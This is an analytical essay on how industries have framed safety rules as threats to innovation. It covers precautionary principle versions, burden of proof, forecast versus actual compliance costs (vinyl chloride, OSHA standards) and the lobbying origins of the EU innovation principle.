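# How industry framing of innovation against precaution shaped the regulation of chemicals, drugs and genetically modified crops, and what it suggests for AI

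## Innovation framing, precaution and the burden of proof

Governments try to prevent new technologies from harming people and the environment by requiring tests, setting limits, issuing permits and sometimes banning products. Much of this regulation in rich countries dates from the 1960s and later, and it covers medicines, industrial chemicals, pesticides, food, cars and aircraft. Companies facing a proposed safety rule have often argued that it would hold back innovation, so that fewer new products appear, growth slows and foreign competitors get ahead. AI companies and their trade groups now make much the same argument about proposed AI rules. The history of the older industries shows what happened when governments accepted this argument and when they regulated anyway.

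### Innovation framing and its neighbours

Innovation framing means presenting a proposed safety rule mainly as a loss of new products, growth or competitiveness. A passing mention of new products is not enough, because nearly every company that opposes a rule makes one. One example comes from the European Risk Forum, the industry-backed group that first proposed the European Union's "innovation principle". According to the OECD's *The PP and innovation*, the group argued that regulation aimed only at avoiding risk stifles new technology.

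Companies also use other kinds of argument. They may dispute the science, either by denying that a product does harm or by insisting that nobody has shown it does. David Gee, in the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* (2013), describes how makers of leaded petrol kept a near-monopoly on research into their own product from 1925 until the 1970s. They claimed that the "normal" lead levels in people's blood at the time were natural and therefore safe. Innovation framing does not require disputing the science, because a company can fully accept the hazard and still object that a rule would prevent too many future products.

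Objecting to a rule only because of its cost is also different from arguing that it would hinder innovation. In 2001 the US government was deciding whether to cut the arsenic allowed in drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) put the cost at more than $200 million a year and the lives saved at anywhere from five to over a hundred a year. A water company could object to that cost without making any claim about innovation. Accountants can also check the cost of compliance afterwards, but they have no records for a product that nobody developed.

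Some companies also offer to regulate themselves. Gee mentions nanotechnology companies, including BASF, that worked with civil society groups on codes of conduct. A company that offers a code accepts that someone must manage the hazard, and disputes only who should write and enforce the rules.

Companies can use several of these arguments at once, but each has to be tested with different evidence. Researchers can test a denial of harm with toxicology and an offer of self-regulation with a record of compliance. To test a claim about lost innovation, they have to compare what companies developed under the rule with what they would have developed without it, which is much harder.

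The definition is harder to apply when the argument comes from patients. According to an essay from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, AIDS groups have watched the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medicines companies may sell, and have publicised its delays. Patients who present a testing rule mainly as a loss of new medicines are using innovation framing, even though no company is speaking, because the definition depends on the content of the argument. Who profits from an argument is a reason to scrutinise it, but does not affect whether it is true.

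Independent scientists who oppose a rule are often arguing about where the risk lies, not about lost innovation. The US National Research Council concluded in 1989 that gene-spliced organisms and conventionally bred ones obey the same biological laws, and that gene-splicing is the more predictable method. Dozens of scientific bodies have advised regulators to look at a plant's properties and disregard the technique used to produce it. This argument would hold even if nobody wanted new crops. The Hoover essay, a polemic against precaution, turns it into a case about lost innovation by adding that US requirements make field trials of gene-spliced organisms 10 to 20 times as expensive.

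Finally, the warning may be true. The US Congress tightened drug approval in 1962. David Vogel (2003) reports in *The Politics of Risk Regulation in Europe and the United States* that nearly four times as many new medicines appeared in Britain as in the United States during the 1960s, though this figure includes the years before the law changed. A US government study tracked 14 significant drugs and found that 13 reached patients in Europe years before patients in the United States. A company that had forecast this delay would have been using innovation framing, and it would have been right. Calling an argument innovation framing therefore does not imply that it is wrong. But a correct forecast of delay does not prove the rule was a mistake, because the extra testing may also have prevented harm.

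### The precautionary principle

Many disputes about lost innovation are also disputes about precaution. The versions of the precautionary principle all hold that scientific uncertainty about a serious harm is not a reason to postpone protection against it. The idea began as the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, or "foresight principle", in German air-pollution law of the 1970s, as Bourguignon (2015) recounts in *The precautionary principle*, a briefing for the European Parliament. No definition is universally accepted, so the wording of each text matters.

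At the 1992 Earth Summit, governments adopted the *Rio Declaration*. In Principle 15, they agreed that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, "lack of full scientific certainty" does not justify postponing "cost-effective measures". The principle does not specify which measure a government should choose or who has to supply the evidence.

The Wingspread Statement goes further by dropping the condition that damage be serious or irreversible. Any threat of harm to health or the environment is enough, and precautionary measures "should be taken" in response. The statement also says that whoever proposes an activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof". It came out of a meeting of thirty-two scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists in Racine, Wisconsin, in January 1998. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN),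 one of the organisers, included the full text in its account of the meeting, *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998).

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) is longer and more cautious because officials had to apply it. They should start with as complete a scientific evaluation as possible, and invoke the principle only if that evaluation gives reasonable grounds for concern but cannot determine the size of the risk. Any measures must be proportionate and consistent with earlier ones, take account of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and remain open to revision as the science develops. The Commission accepted that a total ban is sometimes the only possible response, and that doing nothing is sometimes the right one. It said lawmakers may place the burden of proof on the producer in particular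 cases, but not as a general rule.

Scholars sort these and many other texts into weak and strong versions of the precautionary principle. A weak version permits regulation under uncertainty. A strong version makes regulation the default and requires the company to overcome it. Rio is the standard weak text and Wingspread the standard strong one, while the Commission's guidelines are weak with an option to reverse the burden of proof. Sunstein borrows a finer scale of four versions from the legal scholar Richard Stewart. In the mildest, uncertainty does not preclude regulation. In the second, regulators add a margin of safety below the level at which anyone has found harm. In the third, they require the best available technology unless the activity's defenders show that it poses no appreciable risk. In the strictest, they prohibit the activity unless its defenders show the same.

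### Sunstein's objection and the replies

Sunstein accepts the weak version of the precautionary principle as a truism, though a useful one against private groups that demand unambiguous proof of harm before any regulation. He objects to the strong version, which he takes to require regulation wherever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even when the evidence is speculative and the cost is high.

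Sunstein argues that regulation carries risks too. Slow drug approval protects patients from badly tested medicines but also keeps good medicines from people who need them. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. Restrictions on genetically modified food might prevent ecological damage, or might deprive poor countries of cheaper and more nutritious crops. The head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) feared that a costly arsenic standard would push households onto private wells with worse water. If a possible harm is enough to rule out an action, it rules out the product, the restriction on the product and the decision to do nothing. Industry usually complains that precaution leads to too much regulation, whereas Sunstein objects that the principle, applied consistently, gives regulators no guidance.

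He thinks people still find guidance in the principle because they look at only some of the risks. They feel a loss from something new more strongly than a benefit they miss out on, they trust nature too much, and they focus on dangers that come easily to mind.

Noah Sachs's *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (2011) replies that Sunstein built his definition from some of the most radical formulations. In Sachs's version, only a serious threat triggers the presumption in favour of regulation, and a company can overcome it by showing that the risk is acceptable, without having to prove that it is zero. A legislature could even make cost-benefit analysis the test and have the company do the analysis. Sachs adds that the US has applied strong precaution for decades in drug approval, pesticide registration and permits for power plants and hazardous waste sites, and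 that the US drug industry became the most innovative in the world under it.

These working systems show that putting the burden of proof on companies does not literally cause paralysis, but not that it leads to safer outcomes. Drug approval is Sunstein's leading example of precaution that may cause deaths. Sachs also cites the antibiotics developed since the 1940s as evidence that invention survives this burden, but the example is weaker than it looks because, as he notes elsewhere, until 1962 a US drug application counted as approved unless the FDA objected.

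Sachs and Sunstein are closer than their titles suggest. Sachs concedes that strong precaution should not govern every risk and that legislation has to supply the details. But a legislature choosing which products to hold back has to compare the risks of allowing them with the risks of holding them back, which is what Sunstein wanted. Strong precaution fails as a universal rule but can work for a chosen class of products, and whether it works well there has to be judged on evidence from that class.

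### Burden of proof and the two errors

The burden of proof is the duty to produce the evidence, and it falls either on the company to show safety or on the regulator to show harm. The standard matters as much as who must meet it, since "no appreciable risk" is far harder to prove than "benefits greater than risks".

Premarket approval puts the burden of proof on the company, which may not sell a product until a regulator has reviewed the required tests and authorised the sale. *Between Permission and Protection* (Larouche and Yu, 2025) describes how this usually works. Lawmakers define a class of products, such as "drugs", and forbid their sale without authorisation. The company then pays for the tests, which for a drug run from the laboratory through animals to human trials and take many years. The regulator checks the results against fixed criteria, which for drugs are safety, efficacy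 and consistent quality.

Outside such classes, companies usually sell a product first, and the authorities respond to evidence of harm with warnings, recalls or bans. Digital products have mostly developed under this system. Drugs also need control after sale, because trials miss some harms. Larouche and Yu cite an estimate that adverse reactions to medicines cause about 200,000 deaths a year in the European Union.

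Regulators can err by approving a harmful product (false approval) or by blocking or delaying a good one (false rejection). These names are less confusing than the statistical ones, because Larouche and Yu call false approval a Type II error and the Hoover essay calls it Type I.

The Hoover essay also argues that officials are punished far more for approving a harmful drug than for delaying a useful one. Mistaken approvals bring hearings and hostile editorials, as with the swine flu vaccine the FDA approved in 1976, which left a small number of people temporarily paralysed. A patient who dies waiting for a delayed drug seldom makes the news. Alexander Schmidt, a former head of the FDA, said the agency could not find one case in its history of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a drug. Officials who want to keep their careers will therefore lean towards rejection.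 This argument is persuasive for drugs, whose side effects often show up quickly in identifiable patients, but it fits slow and scattered harms badly, because mistaken approvals that cause them can also escape attention. Leaded petrol stayed in use into the 1990s, although public health scientists had warned about it in 1925.

### One solvent under two laws

A hypothetical new solvent cleans circuit boards better than anything on sale, but at high doses it gives some rats liver tumours. Nobody has studied workers who breathe small amounts of it, and toxicologists put the chance that it causes cancer in them at 20 percent.

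Suppose toxicologists estimate from rat studies that a solvent has a 20 percent chance of causing harm. In Country A, the regulator may ban a chemical only after showing that it is more likely than not to cause harm, so the solvent goes on sale. In Country B, a company may sell a chemical only after showing that the chance of harm is below 5 percent, so the solvent stays off the market. Both countries have the same evidence, and they would have reached the same decision had the estimate been 2 percent or 80 percent. The burden of proof decides the cases in between, which are likely to include new products that have had few tests.

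If the estimate is right, 20 of every hundred such solvents are harmful and 80 are safe. Country A sells them all and makes 20 false approvals, while Country B sells none and makes 80 false rejections. Country A makes fewer errors, but the better policy also depends on how much is lost with each kind of error. Selling is better on average if 0.8 × (the benefit of a safe solvent) exceeds 0.2 × (the damage from a harmful one), which means the damage must be less than four times the benefit. Similarly, Country B's 5 percent threshold makes sense if the damage is about 19 times the benefit, and Country A's 50 percent threshold makes sense if the two are equal. People who argue over the burden of proof often disagree about how large the damage and the benefit are, without having measured either.

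The laws also affect what companies find out. In Country A, the company has little reason to pay for a study of workers, since it is already selling the solvent and the results could only hurt it. In Country B, it must pay for the study or give up on the solvent. Suppose the study costs $5 million and would show that the solvent is safe. A company that expects to earn $20 million pays for the study, and Country B gets the solvent late, but with evidence that Country A lacks. A company that expects to earn $3 million drops the project, and Country B loses a safe product for good. Sachs defends putting the burden on companies because it makes them do the research. Innovation framing is about the loss of products like the abandoned solvent. Only experience can show which effect is larger in a given industry.

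US law has required companies to prove new drugs safe and effective since 1962. For industrial chemicals, the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 left the burden of proof largely on the EPA, while the European Union later moved much of it to manufacturers. American and European regulators considered largely the same genetically modified crops and the same science but wrote very different rules. In all three sectors, people have argued about lost innovation for decades, long enough to compare industry's warnings with what followed. The sectors also differ in who bears the risk. A drug mainly affects the patient who takes it and may be that patient's only hope, while a chemical or a crop can affect people who never chose it and gain nothing from it.

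## The argument that safety rules cost innovation, premise by premise

A company that opposes a safety rule for the sake of innovation is making several claims at once. In full, the argument has four premises:

1. The rule will raise the cost of bringing a product to market, or the time it takes, by a stated amount.
2. The extra cost or delay will reduce the number or quality of new products.
3. The lost products are worth more than the harm the rule prevents.
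4. No cheaper rule would prevent the same harm.

If the first three premises are true, the proposed rule does more harm than good. Concluding that the government should leave the product unregulated also requires the fourth premise, because without it, a less burdensome rule might prevent the same harm with fewer products lost.

### Forecast and realised costs

Researchers can test a cost claim directly if someone forecast the amount beforehand. Once companies have complied, researchers estimate what compliance cost and check whether it was near or above the forecast, which supports the claim, or far below it, which counts against it. The estimate still involves some guesswork because nobody can observe what the same companies would have spent without the rule.

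*On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compares regulators' published cost forecasts for 28 rules with later estimates of the actual costs, usually made by independent analysts. Most were American environmental and workplace rules. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for only 3.

Regulators' forecasts of the cost of each unit of pollution removed were too high about as often as they were too low, unlike their forecasts of total costs. An earlier version of the study with 25 rules, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), counted a forecast as accurate if the outcome fell within its stated error bounds or within 25 percent of it. The EPA's unit cost forecasts were too high for three rules, too low for four and about right for four. Those of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates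 American workplaces, were too high for three, too low for two and about right for three. Total costs came in low largely because the rules removed less pollution than regulators expected. In some cases there was less pollution to begin with, and in others companies did not fully comply. OSHA's consultant expected three steel firms to spend about $91 million on a standard for coke ovens, but they spent $5 million to $7 million, mainly because they did not do everything the standard required.

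These were regulators' forecasts. There is less evidence on industry's forecasts, but it suggests larger errors. A consultancy found in 1980 that the EPA's forecasts of capital spending ranged from 26 percent below to 156 percent above what companies reported, and that industry's overestimates were somewhat larger. In California, an industry estimate put the extra cost of a low-emission car at $788. The state regulator forecast $114 and later found in a survey that it was $83.

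Some well-known comparisons exaggerate how far forecasts overstated the cost of regulation. Before the United States capped sulphur dioxide from power plants in 1990, industry estimates ran as high as $1,500 a ton, ten times the roughly $150 at which permits later traded. Analysts who compared equivalent figures found a forecast of $250 and an actual price of about $125, so the forecast was about twice the actual price.

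### Vinyl chloride

Manufacturers make PVC plastic from a gas called vinyl chloride. In January 1974 the chemical company B. F. Goodrich told the US government that three workers from its PVC plant in Louisville had died of angiosarcoma of the liver, a very rare cancer. The legal limit for the gas in workplace air was then 500 parts per million (ppm). OSHA cut the limit to 50 ppm in April as an emergency measure. Days later, a study commissioned by the industry found the same cancer in mice at 50 ppm. In October OSHA set a permanent limit of 1 ppm, averaged over eight hours. The Second Circuit recounted this history in *Society of the Plastics Industry, Inc. v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (1975), its ruling on the manufacturers' appeal.

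In March 1974 the chemical makers' trade association had called any vinyl chloride limit below 50 ppm "simply a requirement for liquidation of a major industry", according to the Cry Wolf Project, an advocacy site that collects such warnings. At hearings in June, a vice-president of the manufacturer Tenneco said that reaching even five times the proposed level would take two to three years and at least $10 million, according to *Vinyl Chloride Costs On Safety Seen High* (Rolman, 1974) in the Washington Post. The industry also warned that 2.2 million jobs would be lost if production shut down, but the Labor Department disputed that the standard would cause a shutdown.

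The department's own consultant, Foster D. Snell, was hardly more hopeful. Snell calculated that reducing exposure to between 2 and 5 ppm would raise the price of vinyl chloride from 7.41 to 7.69 cents a pound, but eliminating detectable exposure would raise it to 12.71 cents. It also doubted that engineers could get PVC plants below 10 ppm. The firm got its information mainly from visits to plants and companies, so the government's forecast depended heavily on what the industry believed.

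The manufacturers lost their appeal. The judges noted that companies had also called 50 ppm impossible and had then made vast improvements within weeks. Goodrich had cut average exposure in several plants from 35–40 ppm to 12–13 ppm in about half a year. The judges thought the manufacturers needed "more faith in their own technological potentialities". They also relied on a provision in the standard that let companies supply respirators where engineering could not lower exposure to 1 ppm.

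*Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reports that the manufacturers complied fully within 18 months. They spent $228 million to $278 million, while the most credible forecast, from OSHA's technical consultant, had been about $1 billion. Most of their measures were foreseeable, such as fixing leaks and improving ventilation. Nobody had foreseen a new "stripping" process, which came into commercial use within a year and both improved resin production and lowered exposure. Costs rose and the industry lost some capacity, but only modestly.

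The case refutes a forecast about cost and feasibility. It provides little evidence about lost innovation, because the warnings were about plant closures and job losses, not products that would never be invented. The Office of Technology Assessment also considered the case a poor guide to later forecasts, because in the late 1970s regulators began publishing fuller analyses and letting companies challenge them earlier.

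The office studied four more of OSHA's health standards in the same way:

| Standard | Forecast | Actual spending | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton dust in textile mills, 1978 | $280.3 million a year | $82.8 million a year | Mills modernised to meet foreign competition, and the new machines made less dust |
| Lead in secondary smelters, 1978 | $150 million of investment | At most $20 million | Smelters relied on respirators and hygiene, and lead in the air stayed above the limit |
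| Ethylene oxide in hospitals, 1984 | $23.7 million a year | Slightly more | Many hospitals cut exposure well below the limit |
| Formaldehyde in foundries, 1987 | $11.4 million a year | $6.0 million a year | Foundries switched to low-formaldehyde resins instead of adding ventilation |

Only the foundries resemble the vinyl chloride makers in finding a cheaper way to provide the protection OSHA wanted. The textile mills would have bought many of their new machines anyway. The smelters saved money largely by not installing the equipment OSHA had in mind, although the lead in their workers' blood did fall.

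### Why forecasts run high

An overestimate isn't necessarily dishonest. Harrington and colleagues point out that a company's analyst estimating the cost of a proposed rule will often quote the equipment already on sale. It makes little sense to pay engineers to look for something cheaper until the rule is final. When they do look, they sometimes find a simple answer. US officials once estimated that a strict limit on the chemical hexachlorobenzene would force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle. After the limit took effect, farmers changed their practices and had to destroy three.

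Delay can also make an accurate forecast look wrong. Suppose an industry warns that a rule will be ruinously expensive, gets it postponed for several years, and uses the time to develop a cheaper method. The final cost of complying will be far below the forecast, but it might have matched the forecast if the rule had applied at once.

Some of the bias comes from the way agencies work. Companies complain when an agency's cost estimate is too low, while nobody has much reason to complain when it is too high. Agencies also soften rules late in the process and do not always lower the estimate to match.

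Regulators can underestimate costs too. In 1988 the EPA estimated that banning the pesticide aldicarb would cost $135 million. It correctly predicted which substitutes potato farmers would use but overestimated how well they worked. A virus then spread through the potato crop, and that alone may have cost more than $100 million. The EPA later allowed aldicarb to be used again in some places.

Averaging the ratios of forecast to actual costs can also mislead. Suppose two rules are each forecast to cost $100 million, but one costs $50 million and the other $200 million. The forecasts are 2 times and 0.5 times the actual costs, an average of 1.25, which suggests a tendency to overestimate. Yet companies pay $250 million in total, $50 million more than forecast.

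An industry forecast of direct costs is therefore best read as near the top of the likely range. A lawmaker who divides every forecast by four because of vinyl chloride will sometimes be badly wrong. The evidence is also still thin. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) reviewed studies of the actual costs of 13 significant EPA rules. Most of those studies dealt with how companies complied, and only some gave information about unit costs.

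All these comparisons leave out indirect costs, including innovation that never happened. Economists have tried to estimate some of these costs for whole industries, with very different results. Harrington and colleagues cite a study of American steel in which each dollar of reported environmental spending was associated with as much as $12 of total cost. In a study of 11 industries, the figure was 80 cents, which would mean that companies recovered part of the money through savings elsewhere.

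### Whether higher costs mean fewer new products

A rule can cost companies as much as they forecast without reducing the number of new products, if shareholders accept lower profits or customers pay higher prices. To show that a rule reduced innovation, researchers have to compare companies under the rule with similar companies outside it, or the same companies before and after. A fall in patents, product launches or research spending supports the claim if it occurs only where the rule applies.

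Sometimes the loss is easy to see. Factories in Western Europe had for some time used metal presses with a sensor that starts the machine when the operator's hands are clear. These presses were safer and more productive. OSHA allowed them in the United States in 1988, on condition that an outside organisation certify them and recheck them periodically. OSHA expected savings of about $182 million a year against costs of $49 million to $77 million. The Office of Technology Assessment found that almost no American factory had adopted the technology by 1994, and that the certification requirement was a serious obstacle. Newer safety devices that needed no certificate were also taking market share by then, so the requirement may not explain the whole failure.

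Michael Porter, a business scholar at Harvard, argued in 1991, and again with Claas van der Linde in 1995, that environmental regulation triggers innovation that can offset some or all of the cost of complying. The economists Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney disagreed in the same issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* as the 1995 paper. The usual objection is that companies already look for ways to save money, so they would adopt a cleaner process without a law if it were also cheaper. Critics add that engineers who work on compliance have less time for anything else. Porter's defenders reply that managers are busy and overlook savings until something forces them to look.

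The stripping process for PVC fits Porter's account well. The textile mills fit it less well, because much of the pressure to change came from foreign competition. The lead smelters are a counterexample, showing that a strict rule gives companies a reason to look for new technology but cannot guarantee that they will find any. OSHA had counted on new smelting technologies, but the only American smelter of its kind to use one of them went bankrupt in the mid-1980s, and another technology was still "on the horizon" in 1994.

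Porter's claim also has two versions. It is fairly easy to show that rules cause some innovation in ways of complying, but much harder to show that this innovation pays for itself or makes up for products companies would otherwise have developed. Harrington and colleagues add that new technology can make compliance cheaper even when the rule did not lead anyone to invent it.

In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and van Reenen (2023) came closer to isolating cause and effect by using a size threshold in French labour law. A French company that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll, establish a health and safety committee and take on other duties. If such duties discourage innovation, companies just below 50 employees should be the most reluctant to innovate, since a successful new product could push them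 past the threshold.

An early draft of the study by Aghion and colleagues covered more than 150,000 firms from 1994 to 2007, according to the American technology-policy think tank ITIF (2021). The economists found that the share of companies that innovate, measured by patents, drops sharply just below the threshold of 50 employees. Those companies might differ from others for unrelated reasons, so the economists also looked at how companies responded when demand grew in export markets they already served. Companies generally innovated more, but those just below the threshold responded much less.

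The economists then fitted a model of the whole economy to these results. In the model, the duties work like a 2.6 percent tax on profits. They reduce total innovation by 5.7 percent, which lowers annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 percent, and the resulting welfare loss is at least 2.2 percent of consumption. The loss of innovation is confined to patents for incremental improvements and does not extend to radical inventions, which the economists identified by later citations and by the novelty of the patent's text. According to a summary published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the likely reason is that a company that decides to cross the threshold tries for something big enough to take it well past 50 employees.

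This is good evidence that regulation can reduce innovation. But it concerns labour duties, not product safety tests, for which drug approval is the best-studied case. The drop just below 50 employees also reflects the sharp threshold, so exempting small companies from a rule can discourage them from growing. The 5.7 percent figure depends on the model, and the welfare estimate treats the duties as a tax and leaves out any benefit to workers.

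Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that studies of other labour rules have reached different conclusions. Innovation rose after Spain relaxed a similar size-based rule, consistent with the French result. But innovation also rose in American states that gave workers more protection against dismissal, perhaps because employees put more effort into new ideas when their employer could not threaten to fire them. A comparison of multinational companies found that job protection reduced radical innovation but did not affect incremental innovation, the reverse of the French pattern. No general figure exists for the effect of regulation on innovation, so anyone who claims that a particular rule will reduce it needs evidence about rules of that kind.

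### Weighing lost products against harm

A safety rule may be worth having even if it is proven to keep some products off the market. Suppose a government proposes that companies test every new garden pesticide for a year before selling it. The numbers here are invented. Without the rule, companies launch ten new products a year, worth an average of $30 million each to their makers and users. With the rule, they launch eight, which loses $60 million in value. Testing those eight costs $5 million each, or $40 million, and the year's delay reduces their value by 5 percent, or $12 million. In total, the rule costs $112 million.

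The tests lead companies to reformulate some harmful products, but toxicologists disagree about how harmful those products are. The rule prevents 10 cases of serious illness on the low estimate and 40 on the high one. If the government values each case avoided at $5 million, the benefit is $50 million on the low estimate, for a net loss of $62 million, or $200 million on the high one, for a net gain of $88 million. The rule breaks even at about 22 cases. A government that thinks the two estimates equally likely should expect the rule to prevent 25 cases, worth $125 million, and would adopt it because the expected benefit slightly exceeds the cost.

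The value of the abandoned products matters just as much. If one of the two would have been a breakthrough worth $200 million, the cost rises to $282 million and the rule fails even on the high estimate. If the French finding that only incremental patents suffered also held for safety rules, the lost products would mostly be minor, but we can't assume it does.

To support this premise, a company has to estimate both the value of the lost products and the harm the rule would prevent. Researchers can later check the estimate of harm against records of illness and death. The value of the lost products is harder to check, because they do not exist and researchers have to infer their value from similar products sold elsewhere.

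Real decisions often involve ranges as wide as the invented one. The estimates for the American arsenic standard work out at about $2 million to $40 million for each life saved. In 1987 OSHA estimated that new rules against dust explosions in grain elevators and mills would cost a net $5.9 million to $33.4 million a year and prevent deaths and injuries worth $75.5 million. That decision was easier, because the rules were worth having at either end of the range. The Office of Technology Assessment could not check the costs afterwards, but it reported that deaths from such fires and explosions had fallen by nearly 60 percent.

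Governments often know the cost of a safety rule far more precisely than the harm it prevents. In 2025 OSHA proposed dropping a requirement that every worker in vinyl chloride operations receive respirator training. It put the saving at $18,292 a year, or about $4 a worker. Johnson opposed the change on behalf of a consumer group in *Public Citizen Testimony Before OSHA Regarding Vinyl Chloride*, citing a study in which PVC workers died of liver cancer at nearly three times the expected rate. The study measures the danger of the gas, not how many illnesses the training prevents.

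### Cheaper rules for the same harm

A company that says no cheaper rule would work is making a claim about every alternative, so one good counterexample refutes it. The best evidence is a rule that another country or industry already uses, with a record of its costs and of the harm that occurred under it. European experience with the sensor-operated presses suggested that American factories could use them safely, and OSHA might have been able to drop or simplify the outside certification while keeping the sensors.

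A performance standard sets the result and lets the company choose the method, while a design standard might require every foundry to install a particular ventilation system. OSHA's formaldehyde rule was a performance standard that limited how much formaldehyde workers breathed, so foundries could switch resins and spend about half of what OSHA had forecast. Tradable permits give companies more freedom, because the regulator fixes only total pollution and companies decide among themselves who will cut it. Under the sulphur dioxide programme, some power plants found that their older boilers could burn a mixture with 40 percent low-sulphur coal, when engineers had expected a limit of 5 percent. Harrington and colleagues found that regulators had overestimated the costs of seven of the eight rules in their sample that used such economic incentives, but they warn that the sample may have favoured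 incentive-based rules that turned out cheap.

Performance standards work only when inspectors can measure the result soon enough to act on it, as they can with gas in factory air. Inspectors cannot measure a cancer that appears twenty years later in time to act, so a regulator worried about slow harms has to control exposure or require tests.

Tiered testing reduces the cost of those tests by giving every product a cheap screening and reserving expensive studies for those that look worrying. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 new chemicals each need a full study costing $2 million, for a total of $200 million. If a screening that costs $50,000 per chemical clears 80 of them, the total falls to $45 million: $5 million for screening and $40 million for 20 full studies. But the screening may miss some harmful chemicals. If ten of the hundred are harmful and the screening catches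 90 percent of those, one reaches the market without a full study. Regulators can also sort products by risk before any testing. Larouche and Yu mention medical devices, which regulators often divide into classes with different controls.

In *Lessons for New Technologies*, Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, argues that regulators and activists are blocking technologies that are at least as safe as existing ones. He proposes that governments certify safety tests for companies that volunteer. This would cost little and would help a company with a safe product prove it. It would do less about a company that suspects its product is dangerous, because that company could stay out. Customers might avoid uncertified products, but neighbours and workers often don't have that choice.

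In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries out a new product on a limited number of customers for a limited time, while the regulator supervises and relaxes some of the usual rules. The company gets to market sooner, and the regulator gets evidence from real use before deciding on permanent rules. Financial regulators have used sandboxes the most, and the method suits finance because losses usually appear quickly and a company can repay its customers. A sandbox would have been little help with vinyl chloride. The first of the Louisville workers to die had spent 15 years at the plant, so a trial of a year or two with a few hundred workers would almost certainly have found nothing wrong.

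## The innovation principle in European Union lawmaking

Besides opposing particular safety rules, industry groups in the European Union asked officials to check every proposed law for its effect on innovation. They called this the innovation principle. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, adopted a version of it in 2015 and 2016. The check became part of impact assessment, the procedure in which officials compare the likely effects of several options before proposing a law. Industry, led by a tobacco company, had also helped to shape that procedure.

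### A tobacco company's interest in impact assessment

In the mid-1990s British American Tobacco (BAT) feared that European governments would restrict smoking in public places and cigarette advertising. *Working the System* (Smith, Fooks and colleagues, 2010) traces the company's response through internal documents that tobacco companies had to release after US lawsuits. It draws on nearly 6,800 documents, 714 of them about regulatory reform in Europe, and interviews with 16 people. BAT wanted officials to carry out a formal risk assessment and a cost-benefit analysis before regulating. A consultancy advised it to lobby through a "front" organisation and enlist other big companies, suggesting chemical and drug makers as likely allies.

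A tobacco company had good reasons to want more analysis of proposed laws. A company's costs are easier to estimate than the value of avoiding illnesses decades later. Officials also need the company's figures to estimate those costs, so they have to consult it early. If the company dislikes the resulting law, it can attack the analysis behind it.

Smith and colleagues conclude that the lobbying helped secure a change in the 1997 Treaty of Amsterdam that required EU lawmakers to minimise burdens on business. From 2002 the Commission developed its own system of impact assessment, which formally gives economic, environmental and social effects equal standing. A review of 137 assessments from 2005 and 2006 found that more than half did not contain the word "health".

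*Corporate Coalitions and Policy Making in the European Union*, by the same researchers, describes the origins of the European Risk Forum. BAT and the lawyer Stanley Crossick set up an invitation-only Risk Forum inside the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank that Crossick had co-founded. Non-governmental organisations belonged to the centre but could not join the forum, and in 2007 the centre asked the forum to leave because it excluded them. The forum then became independent as the European Risk Forum.

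BAT was probably not the only force behind impact assessment. Other scholars point to governments, particularly the British, that wanted more control over the Commission, or to worries about slow growth and lost foreign investment. BAT's own files naturally show BAT's part most clearly, and few of the documents date from after 2000. Two of the people interviewed for the second article believed the company had played no part, but they offered no evidence. BAT's involvement does not make impact assessment a bad idea, since public health and environmental campaigners have promoted their own versions.

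### From the chief executives' letters to the Council

The campaign for the innovation principle began with a letter in October 2013. Twelve chief executives told the presidents of the three main EU institutions that recent regulatory policy was harming innovation in Europe. In November 2014 twenty-two chief executives asked the new Commission president, Jean-Claude Juncker, to make the principle "an overarching priority". These numbers come from Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates lobbying and obtained many of the documents under freedom of information laws. The European Risk Forum's summary puts the number of chief executives who supported the 2013 launch at twenty-two, apparently because it merges the two letters.

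The forum's members included BASF, Bayer, Dow and Chevron, as well as the tobacco companies BAT and Philip Morris until 2018. Its chair, Dirk Hudig, said the tobacco companies had no role in launching or promoting the principle. However, Corporate Europe Observatory found BAT listed as a participant in at least one meeting about the principle with the Commission's research department, in 2017.

On 22 June 2015 the forum published a joint paper with two broader business groups, BusinessEurope and the European Round Table of Industrialists. They argued that Europe was falling behind its competitors in turning research into products, and that officials should evaluate every legislative initiative against an "innovation checklist". Carlos Moedas, the EU commissioner for research, endorsed the principle in a speech the same day. A few months later his department included the principle in a working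 document, citing only the joint paper as its source.

In *Assessment of the State of Play of the Innovation Principle*, a study for the Commission, Renda, Dell'Aquila and colleagues (2026) give academics more of the credit. They say research by Porter and others led to guidance on writing rules that encourage innovation, whereas industry had wanted mass deregulation. Renda contributed to that research himself. The two accounts are compatible, because business groups could have supplied the name and the political pressure while academics supplied much of the content.

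The Netherlands, which chaired meetings of EU ministers in the first half of 2016, wanted to make innovation a central theme. Its diplomats met the three business groups in November 2015 and held a conference with them in January. Other governments turned out to know little about the innovation principle when a working group met on 1 April, so the lobbyists organised a breakfast for national officials six days later, where the Dutch explained what they wanted. Ministers included the principle in the conclusions of their Council meeting on 26 and 27 May. Some governments had asked for a statement that it did not weaken the precautionary principle, and others had objected. The compromise was a footnote that read "the Council recalls the Precautionary Principle". The Dutch argued that putting the two principles side by side in the main text would have devalued precaution.

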